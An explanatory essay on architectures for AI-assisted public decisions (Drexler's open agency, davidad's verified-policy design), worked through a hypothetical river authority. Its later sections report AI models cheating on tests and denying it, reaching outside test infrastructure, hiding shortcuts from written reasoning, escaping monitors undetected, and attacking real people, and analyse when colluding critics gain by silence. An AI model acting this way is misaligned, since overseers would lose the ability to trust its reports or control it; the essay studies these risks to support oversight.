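# Architectures for AI-assisted societal decisions built from verifiable components and human oversight

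## What is a decision architecture, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A decision architecture is the arrangement of AI models, checking programs and people through which an organisation prepares a decision, makes it, carries it out and reviews it. Public bodies have long divided such work among people. For example, a planning office drafts a proposal, a council votes on it, a works department builds it, and an auditor checks the accounts. Several researchers now propose to keep that division when AI takes over some of the jobs, instead of handing the whole decision to one powerful system. The idea in its present form goes back to Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks for people, and argued that nobody needs to build a single artificial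 mind to get the benefits.

Such an architecture is built from components, each with a stated job, inputs and outputs. A component may be an AI model, an ordinary program or a person. In a later essay, *Role Architectures*, Drexler proposed giving AI systems "episodic tasks with designated inputs and action spaces". Each task has a beginning and an end, and the designer fixes in advance what information the system receives and what it may do. Drexler argues that good behaviour is easier to secure in a narrow role. A model that turns rainfall maps into river forecasts has fewer kinds of input to handle than a public chatbot, which has to behave well whatever people type into it.

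### A river authority

A hypothetical river authority runs a reservoir above a town. Every day it decides how much water to release through the gates of the dam. If it releases too little, a storm may fill the reservoir and force a sudden release onto the town, but if it releases too much, farms and households run short of water in August. Every few years the authority also decides which flood defences to build, and therefore whose land stays unprotected. Both decisions break down into the same six jobs, except that a building contractor, instead of the gates, carries out the decision about defences.

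| Job | What it produces | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Inflows for the coming days, or flood risks for the coming decades | An AI model trained on rainfall and river records, or a conventional hydrological program |
| Drafting plans | Several release schedules or defence schemes | AI models, engineers, or both |
| Checking plans | A list of the limits that each plan meets or breaks | An ordinary program for limits in numbers; AI critics and engineers for the rest |
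| Choosing | One approved plan | The duty engineer for daily releases; the authority's board for defences |
| Operating the gates | Gate movements and a log of them | A control program that accepts only approved schedules |
| Reviewing results | A comparison of what happened with what the plan promised | A program for the measurements, an AI model for reading complaints and inspection reports, an auditor for the conclusions |

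Much of the right-hand column is a matter of judgement. An ordinary program suits a job whose rules people can write down in full, such as refusing any release larger than the channel can carry. An AI model can do jobs for which nobody has such rules, but nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Choosing between a wall for the town centre and a scheme for the farms is harder to assign, because it depends on how much each group's losses should count. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) would allow automated decisions where regulation can verify that they are lawful, but finds much less support for replacing people, such as judges, where the outcome depends on weighing values. The paper's design places a legally accountable Board of people over each community that uses AI advice, with consultants and independent auditors around it.

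The duty engineer's signature and the board's vote are human checkpoints, meaning points where a person must approve, reject or change something before the process continues. Sending the engineer a copy of a schedule that is already running does not count as a checkpoint.

### What a checking program needs

Before a program can check a release schedule, somebody has to tell it how the reservoir behaves and what counts as acceptable. The description of how actions lead to outcomes is the world model. For the reservoir, the simplest world model is a line of bookkeeping:

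storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release

A realistic world model would add evaporation, the shape of the valley and the time water takes to reach the town. The specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. Here it might require that storage never rises above the dam's safe level and never falls below the drinking-water intake. The verifier is the program that uses the world model to check whether a plan meets the specification. Since nobody knows tomorrow's inflow, the verifier has to work with a range of inflows or with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that all count as possible.

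Suppose the AI model that drafted a seven-day schedule also supplies seven numbers, each a ceiling on the storage at the end of one day. Starting from today's measured storage, a very short program can check that each ceiling is at least as high as the previous one, plus the largest inflow in the range, minus the planned release, and that no ceiling exceeds the safe level. If every check passes, the reservoir cannot overfill under any inflow in the range. The seven numbers are a proof certificate, meaning evidence that a small trusted program can check without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. The program could calculate the ceilings itself for a problem this small, but certificates are worth using when finding the evidence takes a long search and checking it is easy.

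Everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold is called the trusted base. Here it includes the checking program, the specification, the bookkeeping equation, the assumed range of inflows, the gauge that measured today's storage, and gates that release what the schedule specifies. The term comes from computer security. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* deals with software that comes with a machine-checkable proof of its own safety. In the paper's system, the code that users must trust consists of a definition of safety, written in formal logic, and a small program that checks the proofs. Together they total fewer than 2,700 lines, about a tenth as many as in other systems of the kind.

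A line count covers only code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the mathematical proofs that this operating-system kernel is correct. According to the list, users need not trust the compiler, but they must rely on manual review for the start-up code and some handwritten low-level code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works to specification and that nobody has tampered with it. A similar list for a river authority would be longer, and most of its assumptions would concern things outside the computer.

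### Too much to check, and nowhere to look

An authority with a handful of engineers might compare three designs for a flood wall. If AI models do the drafting, it can have three hundred, each with drawings, cost estimates and a simulation, but no more engineers to review them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory around this imbalance. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. The paper points out that the first AI products to spread widely were those whose output a person can check in seconds, such as chat and images. A flood wall takes far longer to check, since the storm that tests it may not come for thirty years.

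Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because AI takes over the junior work through which people used to gain expertise. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both share the same blind spots. These claims are theoretical. The widening gap is a result of their model, and they have not measured it in any public body.

The arithmetic behind the shortage is simple, and *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) sets it out. Let *m* be the share of checking that programs can do at any volume. The rest needs people. When there are too few of them, the share of candidates that gets a check is

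*m* + (1 − *m*) × (human capacity ÷ human workload)

With *m* at 0.2 and enough people for half the human workload, the share of plans checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A river authority in that position with 100 draft plans would check 60. If its models then produce 200 drafts and the staff stays the same, people can cover only a quarter of their workload, and the share drops to 0.4. The authority now checks 80 plans and leaves 120 unchecked, up from 40. The formula gives no error rate, and the unchecked plans may all be sound. An architecture can try to raise the share checked by making more of the checking mechanical, which increases *m*, or by reducing the human effort each plan needs.

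If the authority throws most drafts away unread because it needs only one plan, whatever picks the few that people read has already made much of the decision.

Giving all six jobs to a single AI system would clear the queue but remove the points where people can inspect the work. Suppose the system's forecasts run too low in wet winters. When the jobs are divided, the forecast is a document that an engineer can compare with the gauge readings before anyone drafts a schedule. In the single system, the forecast may exist only as an internal state that directly determines the schedule, and the process that made the mistake also produces the report on how the winter went. Stopping the system would stop all six jobs, including operating the gates, possibly during a flood.

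In 2023, Drexler made the general case against merging planning, strategic choice, execution, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. He thought merging them would have serious drawbacks and would only seem simpler. He exempted narrow tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving a car, where a single agent may be both efficient and harmless. His argument concerns long jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Flood defence is a job of this kind, although moving the gates, taken alone, is closer to driving a car.

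### From AI services to compound systems

When Drexler wrote the 2019 report, most studies of very capable AI pictured one rational agent pursuing a goal. He started instead from how engineers build software. They decide what service they want, then ask what combination of narrower services could provide it. His standard example was a translation system, which may draw on enormous knowledge of the world but still has the job of turning one text into another. His example of a broad undertaking was biomedical research. That work consists of developing techniques, running experiments, allocating money and reviewing proposals, and physicians, regulators and citizens' groups each hold part of the authority. People sometimes overlook this when they imagine telling an AI to "cure cancer".

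In Drexler's account, individual services can be opaque while the system as a whole stays transparent, provided that people can see what passes between them. He did not expect AI to take over the large choices. Speed favours machine control in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but quality matters more than speed in strategy, and a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options and let people choose. He thought senior decision-makers would want to keep their authority anyway. This argument depends on people being able to tell good options from merely attractive ones. Drexler recognised that competition might reward systems whose advice is perversely appealing, and that even effective oversight does not prevent harm when people get what they only think they want.

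Two proposals then named the idea "open agency", meaning a system in which separate components propose, criticise, choose, carry out and monitor plans. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in December 2022 by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), sketched a version that relies on formal proof. He has since largely replaced it with a research programme called Safeguarded AI. Drexler's version, from 2023, relies on competing AI models and independent critics.

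Meanwhile, commercial developers moved towards compound AI systems, which combine several models and other programs on one task. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 AI agents in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 development teams. Of the agents in the survey, 59% coordinated more than one model. The interviewed teams gave reasons such as saving money on easy subtasks, adding speech, or keeping an old model running because its replacement would break the workflow. None of these reasons concerned making decisions easier to inspect. Yet the systems still relied heavily on people. In the survey, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The sample is skewed towards the researchers' own professional networks and dates from 2025, so the percentages describe early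 practice better than the field today.

By 2026 such systems were routine enough that Salesforce's *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* described the computing infrastructure behind the company's customer-facing agents and code analysis. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes something closer to a decision architecture, in which a group of agents worked on the analysis of starlight while human researchers set the objectives, reviewed the findings and decided what to report. Among other things, the agents caught an inconsistent evaluation procedure. But the account relies on a summary that the coordinating agent wrote afterwards, and it doesn't measure how often the team succeeded or how much human effort the work took.

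### Two hopes

These proposals rest on two different hopes. One is that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. Drexler states this most openly. In a retrospective on his recent essays, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that "trustworthiness emerges from task and governance structures", without a guarantee that every component is reliable. Several models draft plans and others search them for faults, so a bad plan survives only if all the critics miss the fault or conceal it. Drexler's 2019 report lists conditions that would make concealment likely, including having a small number of similar systems that interact repeatedly and can observe each other's moves. A designer can avoid these conditions by using many differently trained systems that keep no memory between tasks and receive only the information each task requires. Drexler argued that adding untrusted components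 can then make the whole system safer.

The other hope is to rely on components with proven properties. The AI that drafts a plan can then be arbitrarily capable and untrustworthy, because a plan can't proceed without a valid certificate. In davidad's proposed scheme, AI can affect how long the checking takes but never whether its result is correct. The seven ceilings for the reservoir work the same way on a very small scale.

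An authority could build on both, using rival models to draft its flood defence plans and a verifier to enforce the dam's limits. But the two hopes need different evidence. Testing the structural one requires finding out how often several components miss the same mistake, while testing the other requires showing that the world model and the specification fit the actual river.

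## How would separate proposers, critics, executors and monitors reach a decision?

The most developed proposal for this kind of structure is Drexler's open agency model, published in February 2023. Drexler started from the fact that a generative model asked for a plan can produce fifty, most of which the user throws away. In his design, people state a goal and several different models compete to propose plans for meeting it. People choose a plan with help from critics, and separate agents then carry it out in small steps. Monitors send the plan back for revision when the results diverge from it.

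Drexler warned that people may get only one chance to set the goal of a single powerful agent. In an open agency, the goal is a prompt that people can rewrite, and the plan is a document that passes between components.

### A flood plan from brief to building site

Suppose the river authority wants to protect its valley for the next fifty years. The board writes a two-page brief with a budget of £40 million, a rule that the reservoir must keep supplying the town, and a request for options that differ in who bears the burden. It sends the brief and the same survey data to models from several developers. One model proposes a wall through the town centre, another proposes moving the embankments back to let floods spread over farmland, and a third proposes a small upstream basin combined with grants for raising houses.

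The critics have separate assignments. One examines the hydraulics and finds that the wall works only while the old road bridge stays clear of fallen trees, because a blocked bridge would push water back into the town. Another examines costs and finds that the farmland scheme pays farmers for the first flood but not for later ones. The proposing models revise their plans, and the board receives all three with the remaining objections attached. Members can question an AI adviser, for instance about what happens to the farmland scheme if land prices double. They choose that scheme. (Whether the advice improves their choice depends on how well they notice its mistakes.)

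Execution then breaks into jobs that end on a fixed date. One agent orders ground surveys, another drafts purchase offers up to a price limit but can't sign them, and a third schedules contractors for the first 400 metres of embankment. In Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, specialised agents compete for such jobs on reliability, cost and punctuality.

A monitor compares the survey results with the ground conditions in the plan and finds peat under one stretch, where an embankment would sink. It reports this to the authority's engineer, who stops work there and sends that stretch back to the proposing models with the new data. Drexler treats this kind of revision as ordinary planning. A sensible plan already sets out how and when people will revise it, so he thinks corrigibility, meaning a system's acceptance of correction, comes with the process and needs no separate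 solution.

### Roles, not abilities

The model describes roles and the relationships between them, and a large AI system of any ability could fill any or all of the roles. The same system could design a flood wall and later, with new instructions and no record of that work, look for faults in a rival's design. Drexler warned in 2023 against mistaking the model for a proposal to use many small, limited AIs. In his 2026 restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that more capable systems would simply do each job better.

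The limits therefore have to come from the jobs the agents are given. Drexler reasons that an agent hired to finish a survey by June for £80,000 has no use for extra money or influence, and that using more resources than necessary counts against it. He contrasts this with an open-ended goal, which a system can always pursue further by gaining more power.

However, instructing a system to respect a limit doesn't guarantee that it will. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage. An agent on the flood project could face a similarly impossible task if its deadline and budget conflicted. Making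 the purchasing agent unable to sign a contract would protect the authority better than instructing it not to.

### Why structure might make the result trustworthy

In 2023, Drexler assumed that components would usually do roughly what people intend, and argued that separating them would make the remaining failures less harmful. In a 2025 essay that adapts material from the 2019 report, he considered the harder case of components that might deceive people, and asked what would make collusion "a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI".

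Drexler gives no formula, but a simple bet captures the reasoning. Suppose a critic finds a dangerous fault in the wall design. Reporting the fault brings a reward *r*. Keeping quiet brings a benefit *b*, but only if every other critic keeps quiet too, which has probability *q*. Silence is the better bet only when

*q* × *b* > *r*

A designer can discourage silence by raising the reward for finding faults or by lowering *q*. Adding critics lowers *q* because any one of them might speak up, and preventing them from coordinating lowers it too. The argument weakens as success becomes more valuable relative to the reward for honesty. If success is worth a thousand times that reward, the inequality implies that a critic does better by staying silent as soon as *q* exceeds one in a thousand.

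Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that disrupt it. He pairs the second six with design choices that he considers natural for reasons other than preventing collusion.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How a designer could bring about the harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Have several competing systems propose plans |
| Collusion works even if some refuse to join | One defector is enough to spoil it | Use varied critics, any one of which can expose a bad plan |
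| Similar actors, with shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Reward proposers for good plans and critics for finding faults |
| Any pair can communicate | Information flows through a few limited channels | Decide which component may send what to which, and block the rest |
| Repeated decisions, with actions that others can observe | Single decisions that others can barely observe | Apply a fixed model to each problem, with no memory of the last one |
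| All actors know that these circumstances hold | Actors lack shared knowledge of the situation | Train each component on what its task requires, leaving out general circumstances |

Much of the right-hand column is good practice even when nobody fears a conspiracy. An authority would want several proposals and several reviewers anyway, and software engineers limit the connections between components because each connection can fail.

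### Do today's models meet the conditions?

The river authority could arrange some of this itself. It can buy more critics, restrict what they share with each other and clear their memory after each case. It can also rule that one well-supported objection stops a plan, although a critic that raises false alarms could then delay the flood defences for months. The authority has much less influence over how developers train the models.

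Fifty critics running on one base model add little diversity. If one copy would fail to report a fault, the others probably would too, which pushes *q* towards one even if the critics never communicate. Using models from different developers should help, but those models learn from much of the same public text and are trained with similar methods.

Recent tests suggest that models from different suppliers can share bad tendencies. AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor that detected the cheating may have missed some.

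In a second case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried during an AISI test to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

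These models were not colluding, but the results still weaken the assumption that a critic from a second supplier will have different tendencies. Correlated errors are dangerous even without collusion, because honest critics might let a bad plan through if they all overlooked the same fault.

The condition about single decisions is harder for executors and monitors to meet than for proposers and critics. Drexler first made the argument about systems that answer questions, and added in 2025 that the answers may include plans. Proposers and critics fit this description, since they can read one file, write one response and stop. Executors and monitors deal with each other for as long as the building work lasts, and a monitor has to observe what an executor does. An authority could bring in a new monitor at each stage and give it only logs and measurements, but would lose what the previous monitor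 had learned about the site.

Today's general-purpose models fit the last row of the table worst. They are trained on a vast range of text, including public discussion of how people supervise AI, so they may work out what a designer has chosen not to tell them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

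Game theory and experience with human auditors and competitors make it plausible that these conditions reduce collusion, but Drexler's 2025 and 2026 essays do not measure how much each one reduces it among AI models. The essays report no experiment that varied the conditions one at a time when models stood to gain from colluding.

### What can people learn from reading a plan?

An open agency depends on readable documents. Drexler argued that a plan can't exist only as activity inside a neural network, because another component must be able to carry it out. He added that people may also be able to understand the plan, "with caveats", and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

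The argument is strongest for what the plan would do. If the wall is to stand three metres high along Mill Street, the drawings have to show this or the contractor will build something else. The argument is weaker for why the model proposed the plan. The farmland scheme may rest on a choice of rainfall records that makes it look cheaper, and the model may give a sensible-sounding explanation that played no part in that choice. Engineers can rerun the calculation with other records, but they have to suspect the choice first. Many AI models write out reasoning before they answer, and supervisors would like to use that text to detect such choices.

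Training can make this text less informative, as Google has seen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of a production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

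Anyone judging that model by its reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An open agency could recreate this pressure by accident. Suppose the authority's supplier uses the critics' verdicts to train the next generation of proposing models. Plans would improve where the critics can recognise real faults, but where they respond mainly to how an explanation reads, training would favour explanations that satisfy them. Rejecting poorly explained plans, as Drexler suggests, is therefore safer for filtering finished plans than for training the model that wrote them.

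AISI has found a broader decline in the properties that make AI systems monitorable. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked these properties across AISI's tests of new models and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

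OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A short or empty record of reasoning is therefore now a less reliable guide to how much thinking went into an answer. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers tell them to, but they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Some of these figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

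A monitor that sees only a model's actions, and not its reasoning, can also miss escapes. AISI tested such a monitor in simulated environments. In the most weakly protected one, Claude Mythos 5.2 got past its restrictions undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

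These results come from tests that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often a planning model would mislead a river authority. They do bear on where the authority's monitors should get their information, because an executor's own account is weak evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue to a problem. On the embankment, a surveyor can measure the height and a laboratory can test the soil, which gives monitors evidence that doesn't depend on what the executing agent has written.

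### One component that is capable enough to be dangerous

A well-known objection is that dividing the work merely moves the danger into one of the parts. The wording comes from a July 2022 post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which he replied to an imaginary Drexler about the earlier idea of AI services. Soares warned that his imaginary opponents might misrepresent the real people. People in comment threads sometimes quote the objection as his answer to open agency, but he published it seven months before Drexler's open agency essay.

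Soares thought the separate services might fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful, which would make them irrelevant to the hardest problems. Otherwise, he expected a designer to "wind up with enough AGI [artificial general intelligence] in one of your siloes" to bring back the whole alignment problem of getting a highly capable system to pursue what people want. This worry rests on what he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. After such a turn, a planning model's good behaviour on a thousand flood schemes might give little indication of what it would do next.

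Drexler accepts half of this, since his model allows a component of any ability. He replies that a highly capable planner still has to get its plan past rival planners, independent critics and a human choice, and then takes no part in carrying it out. That is a good reply when a critic can find the plan's fault, but a weaker one if the planner understands the river, or the board, so much better than everyone else that no critic recognises the fault. Equally capable critics would narrow the gap, but more components would then pose the same problem, and the case would depend on the collusion conditions.

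In davidad's version of open agency, the formal check on each plan would limit the harm an untrustworthy planner could do, provided the specification rules out that harm and the world model predicts it. Neither version would create a system that people could safely hand all future decisions to, but an authority choosing flood defences doesn't need one.

Soares's second objection to Drexler's earlier work was that AI systems without such divisions would become powerful enough to end the world before people using divided ones could prevent it. The river authority cannot solve that problem through its own internal arrangements. Drexler himself wrote in 2023 that safety plans must allow for dangerous agents built by others, and that making those agents' goals impossible to achieve may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to reach.

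### Would a merged system do better?

Other critics think the proposal has too little technical grounding. Drexler's 2023 case against merging the roles included no model or measurements. A single agent can also have some of the advantages he lists, since a designer can give it a deadline and a budget and require it to write down its plan before acting. Divided systems can also be hard to redirect. The contractors, staff and political supporters of a flood programme may resist a change of course as stubbornly as any individual, even if they all mean well.

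Drexler's main evidence is that human institutions already work this way. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that spacecraft reach the Moon although no one person understands the whole project and no unified agent controls it. This shows that a divided organisation can do very difficult things, but people have to divide such work because no individual has the time or knowledge to do it all. A sufficiently capable AI might not have that limit. Dividing the work would still provide a monitor that didn't write the plan and has no stake in defending it.

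A merged system also avoids losing information between stages. With separate stages, the agent that found the peat might have noticed that the whole riverbank was softer than expected, but the planners learn this only if the monitor's report includes it. People convey particularly little information by choosing between finished plans. Picking one plan out of 300 conveys about eight bits (log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2), as much as eight yes-or-no answers, while a flood scheme involves thousands of decisions about routes, heights, payments and dates. The board therefore has to express its wishes mostly through the brief and through comments on successive drafts. Drexler's process allows this, because people can change the prompts and revise the plan, but doing so takes time.

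The delay matters more for some decisions than for others. Nobody can wait for several models to review a plan while a storm fills the reservoir, but a new embankment takes years to build, so a month of criticism adds relatively little time. Military planners and companies in fierce competition may feel that they can't spare the month, and some critics expect unified agents to spread for that reason even if divided ones are safer. A fair test would give unified and divided systems the same models, tasks, budgets and access rights, then count both the harmful plans that each let through and the good plans that each delivered too late.

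## How would public goals be turned into a verified policy?

In Drexler's process, the board states its goals in ordinary English and critics judge whether a plan serves them. davidad's Open Agency Architecture of December 2022 would first translate the goals into mathematics, so that a program could check plans against them. It would produce a policy in the technical sense, meaning a rule that chooses an action in every situation that might arise. The rule would usually be a trained neural network.

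davidad had a larger task in mind than running a reservoir. He wanted a powerful AI system that could help end the period of greatest danger from AI without causing a catastrophe of its own. His design separates three activities: describing the world and what people want from it, planning against that description, and acting in real time. He took MuZero as a precedent, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan moves. MuZero's designers didn't train its model to make sense to people, however, and davidad's world model would have to.

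### The ten parts

The table follows davidad's order and takes some details from Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that he proofread.

| Part | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what checks it | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting system | Concerns of the stakeholders' representatives | Principles and outcomes open to negotiation | The representatives | What belongs on the agenda |
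| Modellers (AI) | Data, scientific papers and human ideas | Pieces of a formal world model | Experts, with AI services that look for surprising predictions | Whether each piece fits what they know |
| Version control for the world model | Proposed edits | A current model, with a record of approvals and disputes | Human reviewers | Whether to approve an edit, defer to someone else or record a disagreement |
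| Elicitors (AI) | Wishes in ordinary language | Requirements in the world model's formal language | Other elicitors, which look for outcomes that meet the requirements but that people would hate | Whether the requirements express what they meant |
| Version control for preferences | New requirements, and changes to the world model | Requirements that fit the current model | Human reviewers | Whether a revised requirement still means the same |
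| Policy search | The world model, and requirements under various weightings | Candidate policies | The verified simulator | Nothing at this stage |
| Verified simulator | A candidate policy and the world model | The conditions in which the policy does worst, with guaranteed limits on how badly it does | A proof that the simulator's algorithm is correct | Nothing at this stage |
| Bargaining solver | The value of each policy to each stakeholder | One policy, sometimes by lottery | A public source of random numbers, which lets outsiders check the draw | Beforehand, who counts as a stakeholder and with what weight |
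| Stakeholder review | Reports on the chosen policy and on what would happen without it | Approval or rejection | The stakeholders | Whether to deploy, for example by weighted majority vote |
| Deployed policy | Estimates of the state of the world | Short tasks for narrower policies | Time limits and several separate estimators | Whether to withdraw it and start again |

Suppose the river authority wants a policy for operating its reservoir and flood land. A town council, a farmers' union, a water company and a wildlife trust send representatives. They agree to negotiate over flooding, water supply and wetlands, but not land taxes.

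The modellers turn rainfall records and hydrology papers into equations. davidad hoped to reduce the human work to something like code review, in which programmers read and comment on each other's changes. One AI service looks for futures that the equations allow but that would surprise a hydrologist, such as a summer in which the groundwater refills overnight. Such a future usually means that an equation is missing. If two hydrologists disagree about how fast peat drains, the version-control system records the dispute. The world model can keep both rates as possibilities because davidad's design uses credal sets, which make the model a large collection of models.

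Elicitors help the farmers' union turn a complaint about ruined crops into a limit on how often each field may flood. Another elicitor then looks for terrible outcomes that would still satisfy everybody's requirements. It might find a policy that prevents homes from flooding by demolishing them, and the representatives would then add a requirement to rule it out. If the modellers later divide farmland into pasture and orchards, the union has to say whether its limit applies to both. Kolly and Segerie compare this updating to a routine operation in Git, a version-control program.

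Language models suggest starting points for the policy search, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) inside the world model. For each candidate policy, the simulator searches for the worst conditions using branch-and-bound. It splits the possible conditions into groups, calculates a guaranteed limit on how bad the outcome can be in each group, and further splits any group whose limit is still too high. An AI model may choose which group to split first, since a poor choice only slows the search.

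The bargaining solver then picks a policy that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. The representatives also receive a report on what would probably happen to the valley without the policy. They need it because rejecting every new policy keeps the old operating rules in place, and those may flood the town too.

Once deployed, the top-level policy works with summaries, such as "the reservoir is high and a storm is two days away", and delegates detailed tasks to narrower policies. One of these might move the gates for an hour and then stop. Several programs estimate the state of the river from different sensors, so a single gauge that is faulty or has been tampered with does less damage. If people dislike the result, they can delete the policy and repeat the earlier steps. Kolly and Segerie also include an inspection before deployment, in which people try to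 provoke failures and interpret the network. davidad thought the proof might make interpretation unnecessary, but he expected at least one stakeholder to want it.

The proof lets people approve the neural network without understanding it, but they still have to understand the world model. davidad argued that whatever AI learns about the world should pass through a description that people understand, and that designers can discard the parts that don't fit. He thought this would work for world models but not for policies, because even in a world as simple as Go, the best play is beyond human understanding. Under this rule, the authority would have to discard a rainfall pattern that predicts floods well if no hydrologist could explain it.

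### Four hypotheses and the doubts about them

The plan depends on four hypotheses. The most contested is scientific sufficiency, the hypothesis that people and AI can build a world model that is both accurate enough for the task and understood by a group of people as fully as they understand existing science.

Many critics doubt that anyone could build the model. Kolly and Segerie point out that much scientific knowledge is not in a form that computers can use, that nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule, and that it is unclear how much of nature and civilisation the model would need to include. They knew of no simulation that used infra-Bayesianism, the extension of probability theory that davidad had chosen for handling credal sets. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, estimated that only three people in the world fully understood the essays that set it out, yet experts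 in every field are supposed to review the model.

davidad replies that the model can leave a great deal out. A policy that must prove its actions safe would avoid risky physics experiments, so the model needs nothing below the level of quantum chemistry, and it can apply detailed equations only where they matter. He expected most of the work to consolidate known science instead of discovering more. In his view the project would be among the largest in the history of science but would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's essay found that comparison very implausible and proposed a test case, a factory in which AI makes robots. The reviewer thought useful AI should at least be able to run such a factory, and doubted that anyone could prove it safe by this method.

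The deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that people can write down a set of measurable harms such that keeping all of them near zero would very probably prevent a catastrophe, and that some policy can keep them there. davidad compares this to protecting people's hearing, which requires a limit of 80 decibels but no theory of music. He hoped to define many harms as violations of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. That would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the body.

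One objection is that people don't have formal definitions of harm in mind and judge formal statements poorly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. They could instead look at the likely outcomes and say which they prefer. davidad answers that such judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person, and that laws have reduced harm by drawing increasingly formal distinctions. He also points to Google's codebase, where at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code.

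In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), davidad limited the aim to preventing catastrophe and perhaps completing a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. This makes the hypothesis more plausible but leaves out much of what the valley's residents argue about, such as whether a family received a fair price for its field. Nothing measures fairness the way a gauge measures flooding. Kolly and Segerie add that an incomplete list might be good enough for a few weeks but risky over decades.

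The model-checking hypothesis is that a program can establish firm limits on how a trained policy behaves within the world model, and that this will become practical soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to prefer it. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. For policies that act in an environment, however, model-checking still worked only in simple cases, and they were unsure whether it would scale within a few years. davidad replies that designers can train policies to be easy to check and use very capable, untrusted AI to search for proofs. He adds that a model-checker covers the whole network, while a person inspecting it sees only the parts that happen to be interpretable.

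A commenter on davidad's post thought the difficulty lay instead in choosing the range of models. The range must include at least one model in which a dangerous policy's trick becomes visible, but it must not be so wide that every useful policy fails. No dam would pass the check if the river authority allowed for every conceivable storm, but if it allowed only for storms in its records, it might approve a policy that fails in the next big one. The commenter thought a toy problem should be enough to show whether this balance is possible. davidad agreed and, according to the commenter, put it on his list of things to demonstrate.

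davidad was most confident about time-bounded optimisation, the hypothesis that designers can train effective policies whose reward depends only on what happens before a deadline. Such a policy gains nothing by holding on to power afterwards. Kolly and Segerie mention a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for a narrow one, although davidad had written in 2022 that the founding coalition might allow the top-level policy some decades. He describes the technique as a shutdown timer and concedes that it doesn't provide a shutdown button.

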